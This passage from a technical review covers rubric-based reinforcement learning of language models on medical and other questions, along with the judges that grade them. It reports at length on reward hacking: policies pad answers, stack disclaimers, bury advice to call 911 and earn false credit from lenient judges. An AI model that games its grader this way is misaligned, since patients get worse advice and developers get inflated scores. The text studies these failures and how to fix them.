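| The judge infers content that the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | "A slightly low haemoglobin reading is normal in pregnancy." |
| The judge accepts a match at the wrong level of detail | 29.4% | "The body makes more blood during pregnancy." |

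The first answer leaves out the dilution. The second leaves out the whole mechanism, but a judge that knows why haemoglobin falls may fill it in, as GPT-4 did when it read diagnoses into medical exam responses, and then give credit for it. The third answer is on the right topic but makes a vaguer claim.

The compound errors occurred even though the instructions told the judge to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing. The one exception was that an answer did not need to contain every example a criterion listed after "such as" or "including". The judges graded a whole rubric in one call, but this does not seem to have caused the errors, because grading each criterion separately changed agreement by less than 1.5 points in the comparison with the medical experts.

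The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made fewer errors than GPT-4o-mini, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. This suggests that the criteria are part of the problem, since a requirement with three clauses gives any judge three chances to overlook something. The share of each type is approximate because a language model labeled the errors and the line between an inferred claim and a vague one is not sharp.

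The taxonomy also describes the errors without explaining what makes a judge prone to them, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. That paper plants known biases in judges and observes how they trigger reward hacking during training.

### Judge strength in other experiments

Other experiments have found a weaker link between judge quality and policy quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues with five different judges, including the same two. This time the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini did better, scoring 0.339 on the English part of HealthBench, compared with 0.322 for the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B.

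The judges in this experiment used implicit aggregation, giving one rating for the whole list. This leaves no individual verdicts to exploit and may reduce the advantage of a judge that checks each criterion carefully. GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, which could favour the policy trained on its ratings. However, Liu and colleagues found similar rankings when they regraded the answers with a model from another family.

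Length may matter more here than accuracy. When Liu and colleagues cut answers off at about 4,000 characters, 97% of those from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge reached the limit, and its score on a sample of 1,000 questions was 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached the limit 43% of the time and scored 0.296. Adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini policy's training cut its average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised its score to 0.314. Much of the extra text had evidently added nothing to the HealthBench score. Using a strong judge did not prevent this growth, and the policy trained with it wrote the longest answers in this experiment.

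Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a broader comparison of 12 training judges. They measured each judge's agreement with three frontier models, then had the same three models score the policies trained with that judge. Higher agreement did not reliably lead to a better policy. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the frontier models more than Grok 4.20 did (F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.71), yet the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with it scored 0.37 on a mixed set of HealthBench questions, against 0.46 for the policy trained with Grok. Very weak judges did harm training. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained with LFM2 24B, whose verdicts were close to chance, collapsed to answers about one token long.

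These results are compatible with the exploitation rates because Plesner and colleagues scored their policies by rubric and did not test for reward hacking. A policy can receive a lot of false credit and still get a respectable rubric score from a better judge, as the medical policy did under GPT-4o-mini. Plesner and colleagues also found that answers to legal and financial questions grew from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000, with every judge they used. They could not tell how much of the added length was useful detail.

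### The self-internalization gap

A developer who trains with a weak judge can't see from the reward when the policy has stopped improving, and a panel of frontier models is expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and let it write answers with the criteria in view. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in its instructions and without it. The self-internalization gap is

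$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{cond}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{prompt}}$ is the log-probability of the answers given the question alone and $\ell_{\text{cond}}$ their log-probability given the question and the rubric. The gap is normally negative, since the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. If training has taught the policy to do unprompted what the rubric asks for, the rubric makes little difference and the gap moves towards zero. If the policy is learning tricks that only work on the judge, the gap should stop closing.

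The comparison depends on the rubric-guided answers being good, and by the panel's grading they were. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine when it could see the criteria, while no checkpoint of the medical policy trained under the weak judge scored above 0.38 without them. The rubric-guided score stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 during that run, so any narrowing of the gap did not come from the rubric-guided answers getting worse.

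The gap and the panel's score had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within the four main runs. Two quantities that both rise through most of a run will correlate anyway, so when they peak is better evidence. Under the weak judges, the gap and the panel's score both peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of each other, while the training reward peaked near the end. For the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter medical policies, the gap and the panel's score peaked at the same checkpoint.

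Stopping at the right moment made little difference, however. Across the three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward would have lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points of panel score on a 100-point scale, and choosing by the gap would have lost at most 0.13. By comparison, the medical policy had gained about 13 points by its peak. The gap also measures progress on the rubric's criteria, so it can't reveal that those criteria are the wrong ones.

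### Correct grading and worse answers

With the strong judge in medicine, the exploitation rate stayed low, HealthBench scores held up and the gap kept closing to the end, so by these measures the training had worked. Mahmoud and colleagues then showed the panel pairs of answers to 500 questions, one from the untrained model and one from the final policy. When the panel graded with the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The same three models judged both times, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal. Under majority voting, both methods produced a winner on 432 questions. On 304 of these, the panel chose the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

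For the verdicts without a rubric, each panel member rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall. *Eat Your Precision* repeated the experiment with the same starting model and source of medical rubrics but a different training judge, and had GPT-5.4 rate the answers under the same instructions. The last column gives its result.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change in *Eat Your Precision* |
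|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.51 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −1.13 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −4.44 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −1.90 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | −0.48 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −1.65 |

Completeness was the only quality that improved in either experiment. The answers also grew longer with training, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters in the first experiment and from 2,432 to 9,195 in the second. One of the long answers, to a question about whether allergies cause coughing, is an example of coverage padding. It reaches a friendly closing line signed "Qwen", starts again under a new heading, and does this twice more. It recommends the antihistamine cetirizine in four separate lists.

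Quality fell less when the training judge was strong. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even the science policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the untrained model.

The exact percentages depend on the judges' instructions, which were to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer without any. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it is strict about the fault that the training produces. *Eat Your Precision* reports that one of its experimental policies, whose answers averaged 6,748 characters, beat the untrained model on 20.7% of medical questions under these instructions and on 88.6% under another study's instructions. The standard policy was not included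 in the second comparison, so nobody knows whether it would still lose under different instructions.

The fall in factual correctness also needs careful interpretation because the scale counted errors regardless of how much an answer contained. It gave 5 points for one or two errors and 3 points for three or four. An answer with twice as many claims will therefore usually get a lower rating, even if each claim is just as reliable.

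### Presence and absence

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the decline to what the rubrics reward. They sorted 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical questions into two classes. A presence-based criterion rewards the answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing. An absence-based criterion concerns faults and requires the judge to check that the answer is correct or that it leaves something out. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. The imbalance is natural, because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer contains but can't list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

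Training moved the policy in the direction that the weights would suggest.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| – specific claims | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| – safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| All absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| – checks of correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
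| – things to leave out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer with little tailoring to the question. Specific claims, which require knowledge, carried almost six times the weight but improved only a third as much.

To see what accompanied these gains, Mahmoud and colleagues compared different checkpoints' answers to the same question. Answers that met more presence-based criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false was essentially uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). The policy's individual statements therefore stayed about as reliable as before, and the additional errors came with the additional text.

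All of this evidence is correlational. Length, coverage and errors all grow during training, and any of them could be a by-product of something else. Repeating the analysis on HealthBench questions doesn't settle the matter. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 there, but the policy also wrote shorter answers to these questions, 3,444 characters on average. That is a likelier reason for the smaller fall than the makeup of HealthBench's rubrics, where Mahmoud and colleagues note that absence-based criteria have a larger share, 22.5% by weight. The policy never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who gave the ratings never saw them, so their balance can't have made the fall smaller.

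A proper test requires changing the reward and training again. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to some categories of criteria or adding criteria that penalize specific faults, and *Eat Your Precision* tried versions of both on medical questions.

| Reward | Wins against the untrained model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weighted sum | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added, on necessity and correctness | 4.3% | 8,457 |
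| More weight on absence-based criteria | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Coverage combined with precision | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Precision here is the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and rubric coverage, so a high value of one can't make up for a very low value of the other. Coverage fell slightly, from 35.7% with the standard reward to 32.5% with this one.

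Reweighting the criteria barely helped, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that the 90-to-9 split is itself the problem. The test isn't decisive, because a language model chose the new weights and may not have raised them enough. The two general criteria probably failed because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers. One of them required every part of the answer to be necessary, with nothing repeated or padded. If all 16 answers in a group break that rule, they all get the same score on it. Precision still separates them, because an answer with 40% padding scores better than one with 60%.

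This evidence suggests that the standard rubric lacks a penalty for each unnecessary or false sentence. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the same reversal to adding up the scores for individual criteria.

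## Medical answers that cover more and advise worse

If the answers get worse because the criteria are added up, the same criteria should do less harm when a program combines them differently. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this by repeatedly training a policy on the same set of medical rubrics, changing one part of the reward each time.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on RubricHub's medical questions. Each run lasted 300 steps, with eight answers per question, and was repeated with three random seeds. Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model, judged the answers during training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from a different developer, graded the trained models on HealthBench.

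HealthBench supplied two scores. Coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble those in the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria. The policy trained on neither set of criteria.

| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Trained on the weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |

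A developer who looked only at coverage would see a gain of 5.5 points and miss that appropriateness fell by more than half. In an 8-billion-parameter version, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop came early in training. In a second set of runs with the small model, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8.

One of the trained policy's answers doesn't mention calling 911 until 2,165 characters in, or roughly 350 words. A judge that checks whether the answer recommends calling 911 can award the point, but someone in an emergency may not read that far. Another user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The policy's reply ran to 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation. The first requires suitable urgency, without a referral so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The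 second requires the answer either to ask for needed information, such as the baby's age, or to give advice for each likely situation.

The size of the drop in appropriateness depends on which model grades the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro measured a drop of 28 points. GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, gave lower scores overall and measured a drop of 19, from 33.7 to 14.4. Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge, measured a drop of only 8. Of the physicians' criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the trained policy to have failed, Doubao-lite passed about 45%, compared with 27.5% for the untrained model. This suggests that, besides padding its answers, the policy had learned to write ones that its judge's family grades leniently.

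DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for a physician on these criteria. Its balanced F1 score on HealthBench's physician labels was 0.62, while physicians averaged 0.65 when compared with one another. It did worst on criteria about how complex a response should be, where it scored 0.45 and physicians scored 0.57. In blind comparisons without a rubric, both outside judges preferred the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of the pairs it decided and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

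### Why padding pays

Each medical rubric has about 30 criteria, so under a weighted sum the average criterion is worth a little over 3 points out of 100, no matter how hard it is to meet.

To check this incentive before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases in ways that imitate what trained policies do, and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it, such as a disease that might explain the symptoms, added 7.3 points. Deleting the answer's key advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, which was no larger than the noise, since a paraphrase that kept the meaning also moved the reward by about one point. If the two effects simply add up, an answer that loses its main recommendation and gains a name scores 6.4 points higher.

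Adding a needless high-risk test changed the reward by only 0.3 points because no criterion forbade it. Naming a general topic earned no credit, so the judge required specifics.

Adding relevant medical material that nobody had asked for raised the reward by 22.7 points, more than any other edit and three times as much as dropping a name. This coverage padding with real content also fits the trained policy's behaviour better than keyword stuffing does, since the policy's answers are four times as long as before and much of their content is relevant to the topic. Many of these sentences would be harmless in a textbook, but they delay the advice in a reply to a worried parent.

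### Paying for groups of criteria

Conjunctive grouping changes the price of each item. A program divides the criteria into groups $I_1, \ldots, I_K$ and gives each group the combined weight of its members. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, where complying with a pitfall means avoiding it. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

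The product is 1 only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. For example, a rubric of 12 equally weighted criteria, one of which is the triage decision (how urgently the patient needs care), could be divided into three groups of four.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Three groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| Misses only the triage decision | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Misses only the reminder to drink water | 0.92 | 0.67 |
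| Misses one criterion in each group | 0.75 | 0 |
| Meets one whole group and nothing else | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An answer that misses the triage decision now loses a third of the reward instead of a twelfth. But it loses just as much for missing the reminder to drink water, because the formula weights all criteria equally. Grouping works by making isolated points worth less. Under the sum, meeting one more criterion always adds 0.083. Under grouping, it adds a third of the probability that the answer also meets the other three criteria in its group. If the answer meets each of those three half the time, independently, the gain is 0.042. At 90%, it is 0.243. A policy therefore earns more by finishing a nearly complete group than by collecting easy points across the rubric.

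*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* builds a method called ProRubric on this idea. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation and rewrites each group as a short description. Every description ends with a failure clause, which names a condition that earns the group nothing, such as delaying urgent care. In a weighted sum, a policy can offset a deduction with points from other criteria, but it can't offset a fault named in the failure clause with anything else in the group. The judge reads each description and returns one verdict for the group.

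In one training example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns the original 32 criteria into four groups.

| Group | Share of the reward | Examples of what makes it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 25% | No advice to seek urgent evaluation, or no advice about not eating or drinking |
| Possible causes | 51% | Only harmless explanations, or a definite diagnosis |
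| Expected examinations and tests | 15% | No mention of CT scans of both regions |
| Clear communication | 9% | Unexplained jargon, or no closing summary of the safety message |

With these shares, an answer that fails to recognise the emergency can still earn 75% of the reward by meeting the other criteria. The list of possible causes is worth twice as much as the instruction to get help, because more of the original criteria concerned causes. The failure clauses can also encourage longer answers, since an answer that gives its safety message near the top must repeat it at the end to earn the last 9%.

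Grouping changed the incentives in the test with edited answers. When the criteria were grouped but not reworded, naming an item no longer raised the score (−0.3 points). Under ProRubric, naming an item added 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero, and adding a needless test now lowered the score by 5.8 points. Deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2 points, probably because many of the untrained model's answers had already failed the group containing that advice and had no points left to lose there.

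*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead keeps the criteria separate and adjusts their scores with a graph of which criteria depend on which.

### Changing one part of the reward

The main experiment trained a separate policy on each version of the reward. The figures below are averages over three seeds, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
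|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
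| ProRubric, graded credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric, everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost by summing. It also raised coverage slightly, so the policy did not improve appropriateness by attempting less. However, ProRubric's lead over the sum varied by seed, at 15.5, 7.7 and 9.4 points in the three pairs of runs.

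The holistic score, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, is a single rating for the whole rubric. In this experiment it did as well as ProRubric, and it scored slightly higher at 8 billion parameters (47.6 against 45.8). It needs no groups or failure clauses, so there is little evidence that ProRubric's extra preparation is worthwhile for medical questions. However, ProRubric's verdicts on separate groups are easier to inspect than a single rating.

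All-or-nothing credit is not essential either. In the graded version, the judge gave each group 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, and appropriateness was 36.3, half a point below strict ProRubric and well within the variation between seeds. A policy can therefore receive partial credit without the full damage of the weighted sum. The successful versions differ in strictness, but none of them scores a criterion alone and adds it to the total.

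Merging everything into one group comes close to binary grading, which often gives all the sampled answers to a question the same reward. This happened in about two thirds of the sets of eight answers, and the policy learned nothing from those sets. Appropriateness was as high as with several groups, but coverage was 1.5 points lower, which is consistent with a weaker training signal.

Reweighting the criteria failed. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave duplicates and formatting requirements no weight, and turned criteria that asked for needless tests into small deductions. Critical criteria made up 13.5% of the total. If all criteria start with equal weights and the categories don't overlap, tripling brings the critical ones to only about 38% of the positive weight. A policy can still earn most of the reward from other criteria, so this test doesn't rule out that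 a more extreme reweighting would work.

Halving the length limit shortened answers by 42%, from 11,700 to 6,800 characters, but hardly changed their appropriateness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that longer answers accompany the damage but don't cause it. However, the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and a user may still have to search them for the urgent advice. A stronger test would train a policy on the weighted sum while keeping its answers near 3,000 characters.

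The closest runs added a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model. With a strong penalty (a coefficient of 0.04), the policy trained on the sum wrote 4,100 characters on average and scored 49.3 for appropriateness, but it kept only a third of its gain in coverage. The two rewards produced much more distinct results with a weaker penalty of 0.01. The policy trained on the sum wrote 12,300 characters and scored 27.9, while the ProRubric policy wrote 4,900 and scored 48.0, with coverage of 30.5. The ProRubric result is the best compromise among the reinforcement learning runs, and it required both the penalty and the grouping.

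### Is summing the cause?

Another run complicates the claim that the aggregation causes the problem. The researchers kept the weighted sum and added one criterion to every rubric, that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. They gave this criterion as much weight as an average ProRubric group. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with verbatim grouping. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1, and adding it to the holistic score gave 44.1.

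*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not count this as part of its method because the new criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria on the test. That is a fair reason to leave it out of a comparison of methods, but it still shows that missing criteria account for some of the damage. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* suggested the same when it blamed rubrics that mostly reward the presence of content.

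Two similar criteria had barely helped in *Eat Your Precision*. The new criterion may have worked better because of its large weight and because the training judge found it unmet in 54% of the untrained model's answers. At that rate, many groups of eight answers include some that meet the criterion and some that don't, and GRPO learns from that contrast.

*Eat Your Precision* suggests that scoring coverage as a weighted sum is not the only cause of the worse advice. Its precision reward still uses such a sum, but the policy trained on it won most of its comparisons with the untrained model, including 74.1% of those on HealthBench. To judge whether a sentence is necessary, a program splits one unit of credit for each criterion equally among the sentences that address it. Sentences whose total credit falls below a threshold count as unnecessary. For example, if four lists recommend cetirizine,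 each recommendation gets a quarter of the credit.

Even there, averaging precision and coverage instead of taking their harmonic mean caused problems. Coverage fell from 32.5% to 26.2% while precision rose only from 53.2% to 55.3%, because a high value of one could now compensate for a low value of the other.

Summing therefore seems harmful mainly when nothing in the reward penalizes extra material. Neither paper tried the other's reward, and they used different base models and tests, so we can't tell from their results which fix is better.

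None of the policies trained by reinforcement learning in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reached the untrained model's appropriateness score of 54.1. ProRubric still adds up points across groups, so extra material can still earn points, and the ProRubric policy's answers are three times as long as the untrained model's. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric policy over the untrained model in 67% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 80%. The untrained model's shorter, more cautious answers score higher on appropriateness but leave most of the conversation-specific criteria unmet.

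Fine-tuning the same model to imitate RubricHub's example answers, each the highest-scoring of six samples by the rubric, did better on both measures. The resulting model scored 66.3 for appropriateness and 35.1 overall on HealthBench, level with ProRubric's 34.7. Using a rubric to choose among six finished answers evidently did not do the same damage as rewarding a model for its rubric score over 300 steps. But imitation lowered scores on tests without rubrics. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy fell by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged.

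### Science, dialogue and writing

The same experiment gave less uniform results in other subjects. To compare subjects, the researchers scored 200 answers in each on four general criteria: whether the answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, includes only helpful material, and separates established claims from uncertain ones. The figures below are changes in this score from the untrained model, so the medical figures differ slightly from those above. The two middle columns come from the test with edited answers and show how much each addition raised the weighted sum.

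| Subject | Naming an item | Adding unrequested material | Change after training on the sum | Change after ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Science rubrics are harder to satisfy by naming things. They have about 7.5 criteria per question, many of which require a derivation or a calculated result. Of 300 naming edits, 195 left the reward unchanged. The policy could still raise its reward by adding correct but unrequested material. Grouping the original criteria or using one holistic score recovered at most 3.2 points in science, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so its rewritten descriptions seem to matter there, though they added little in medicine.

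It is also less clear that the science answers got worse. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the policy trained on the sum in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 151 pairs and the trained policy in 15. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges' verdicts differed on whether the extra detail was worth reading.

Writing improved under both rewards, and nobody has explained why. Adding unrequested material raised the reward by almost the same amount in writing as in dialogue, where the score fell, so the test with edited answers can't predict even whether scores will rise or fall. Writing may have improved because policies trained on it work new material into the text instead of appending it. The subjects also differ in both their tasks and their rubrics, and four subjects are too few to separate the effects of task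 and rubric.

Some questions call for breadth. On ResearchQA, which asks for surveys of scientific literature, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the weighted sum scored 62.9. ProRubric's answers tended to summarise the main methods and sometimes left out niche ones that the weighted-sum policy listed.

### Adjusting health scores for length

A benchmark that adds up criteria rewards padding even if nobody trains on it, because developers choose and advertise models by their scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that long answers can raise HealthBench scores artificially, and since its publication in April OpenAI has reported scores adjusted for length. The company ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the relation between length and score. If $L$ is the length in characters, the adjusted score is

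$$\text{adjusted} = \text{raw} - k \cdot \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points, and a shorter one gains them. The value of $k$ depends on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Points per 500 characters |
|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 |
| HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset | 3.92 |
| HealthBench Professional, 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations | 1.47 |
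| HealthBench Consensus, the physicians' consensus criteria | 0.20 |

Making OpenAI's models wordier raised the ordinary HealthBench score about 15 times as fast as the consensus score. The consensus scores were already around 95 out of 100, so they had little room to rise, but they did not fall as answers grew. This is some evidence that length alone doesn't ruin an answer, at least within the range of lengths these models produce.

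The adjustment can reverse a ranking. The figures below come from the GPT-5.5 card and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | HealthBench, unadjusted | Average length | HealthBench, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

Of the five models on the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score and the lowest length-adjusted score. The adjustment subtracts the average gain from writing more, so a model whose additional sentences are valuable loses as many points as one that pads its answers to the same length. The low adjusted score therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.1's extra text was useless.

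The rule would subtract 58 points from the 32.1 scored by the policy trained on RubricHub with the weighted sum, and 6 points from the untrained model's 26.6. The exact result means little, because an average of 11,700 characters is far longer than OpenAI reports for any of its own models. But the untrained model would clearly score higher, so reporting length-adjusted scores would have revealed the problem, which raw coverage did not show.

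Developers still advertise unadjusted scores. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) presents a medical model that the Korean company NAVER trained partly with reinforcement learning on rubrics. Without its thinking mode, the model scores 41.87 on HealthBench Hard, up from 22.95 for the model it started from. That is the highest unadjusted score among the models compared, including proprietary ones, but a raw score can't show how much of a lead comes from longer answers.

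Developers can also build a length target into a system. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a medical system whose answer-writing step aims for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, with a hard limit of 4,000. On HealthBench Professional, cutting an answer from 4,000 to 2,500 characters adds 4.4 points under OpenAI's rule if the raw score stays the same. Shorter answers may well be better for clinicians, but the gain in points doesn't depend on whether they are.

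The credit for brevity would be risky in a training reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that it raises the HealthBench Hard score from 27.1 to 31.4 for a model whose answers average 1,450 characters. If the credit kept growing at the same rate as answers shortened, an empty reply would receive 15.7 points on that benchmark. A policy that rarely scored higher by answering could learn to write almost nothing.

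*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids part of this problem with a gate, a condition that an answer must meet before its other points count. It also raises the scores of short answers and lowers those of long ones, but an answer with any safety-critical error scores zero regardless of length.

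## Points for content that is not in the answer

Judges also award points for material that is missing from an answer, whereas a padded answer does contain the material that earns its points. Suppose a patient with a stent asks how often to come in for checkups and whether this depends on the region. One rubric criterion is that the answer includes a question about where the patient lives. The policy's answer contains only the statement that guidelines differ between regions. It doesn't include that question or a recommended checkup frequency, but the judge still awards the point for the question.

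Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, call this vacuous credit: the judge gives a criterion a high score although the answer lacks the information or action that the criterion requires. It overlaps with the inferred content that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found among judge errors. The amount of vacuous credit in a reward is

$$v = \frac{1}{P}\sum_k w_k m_k e_k$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge awards it, $e_k$ is 1 if the required content is completely absent, and $P$ is the total credit available. If asking about location is worth 5 of 20 points, the false award adds 0.25 to the reward. Answers that contain part of the required content don't count, so this is a narrow measure.

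Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. Three stronger models graded the policies on held-out questions, and a criterion counted as met only if all three agreed. In both runs the training reward rose while the panel's score fell, and vacuous credit persisted throughout. This doesn't prove vacuous credit caused the gap, since the policy could also have gained from points wrongly awarded for criteria it had only partly met.

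### The deletion test

Fan and Yoon tested whether awards depend on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit removed everything that could satisfy a particular criterion and kept the generic statements. The control edit removed generic statements and kept the required content. The table shows how many of the original awards each judge still gave.

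| Judge | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

GPT-4o-mini dropped 6.9% of its awards even after the harmless control edit, so some of the loss in the other column is noise. When the required content was removed, GPT-4o-mini dropped only 11 more awards in every 100 than it did in the control, and GPT-5.4-mini dropped 25 more. The newer judge is clearly more sensitive to missing content, but it still kept more than two thirds of its awards.

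These figures show how much a policy could leave out without losing the point. They describe edited answers, so they don't mean that 82% of the awards in training were vacuous. The test relies on GPT-5.5 to remove all the relevant content, and Fan and Yoon report no human check of the edits. Still, the result may help explain why deleting the key advice from medical answers barely lowered the reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

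*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ran the opposite test, keeping the answer the same and reversing the criterion. If an answer meets "asks where the patient lives", it must fail "does not ask where the patient lives", so a judge that applies the criterion has to change its verdict. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with candidate answers from Gemma and Llama models, the verdict changed in only 16.8% of the Gemma pairs and 32.2% of the Llama pairs. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some of them may have been faulty despite a manual check. But both tests suggest a judge's general impression of an answer can outweigh the wording of the criterion.

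### How one false award reverses training

Under GRPO, awarding one answer points for content it doesn't contain changes the advantage of every answer in its group. Suppose four answers earn 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and 0.3 of the first answer's 0.7 is for content that isn't there.

| Reward | Rewards of the four answers | Mean | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| As awarded | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
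| Without the false credit | 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.525 | −1.51, +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 |

The false credit causes training to reinforce the worst answer in the group, while the model learns nothing from the two best. Removing that credit gives each answer's training signal the correct sign.

Fan and Yoon show that correcting a single award can reverse the sign of an advantage, but they don't report how often this happens. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the probability for a judge with random, normally distributed errors. If an answer's true reward differs from the group's mean by $\Delta$, the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the group has $G$ answers, its advantage has the right sign with probability

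$$\Phi\left(\frac{|\Delta|}{\sigma\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

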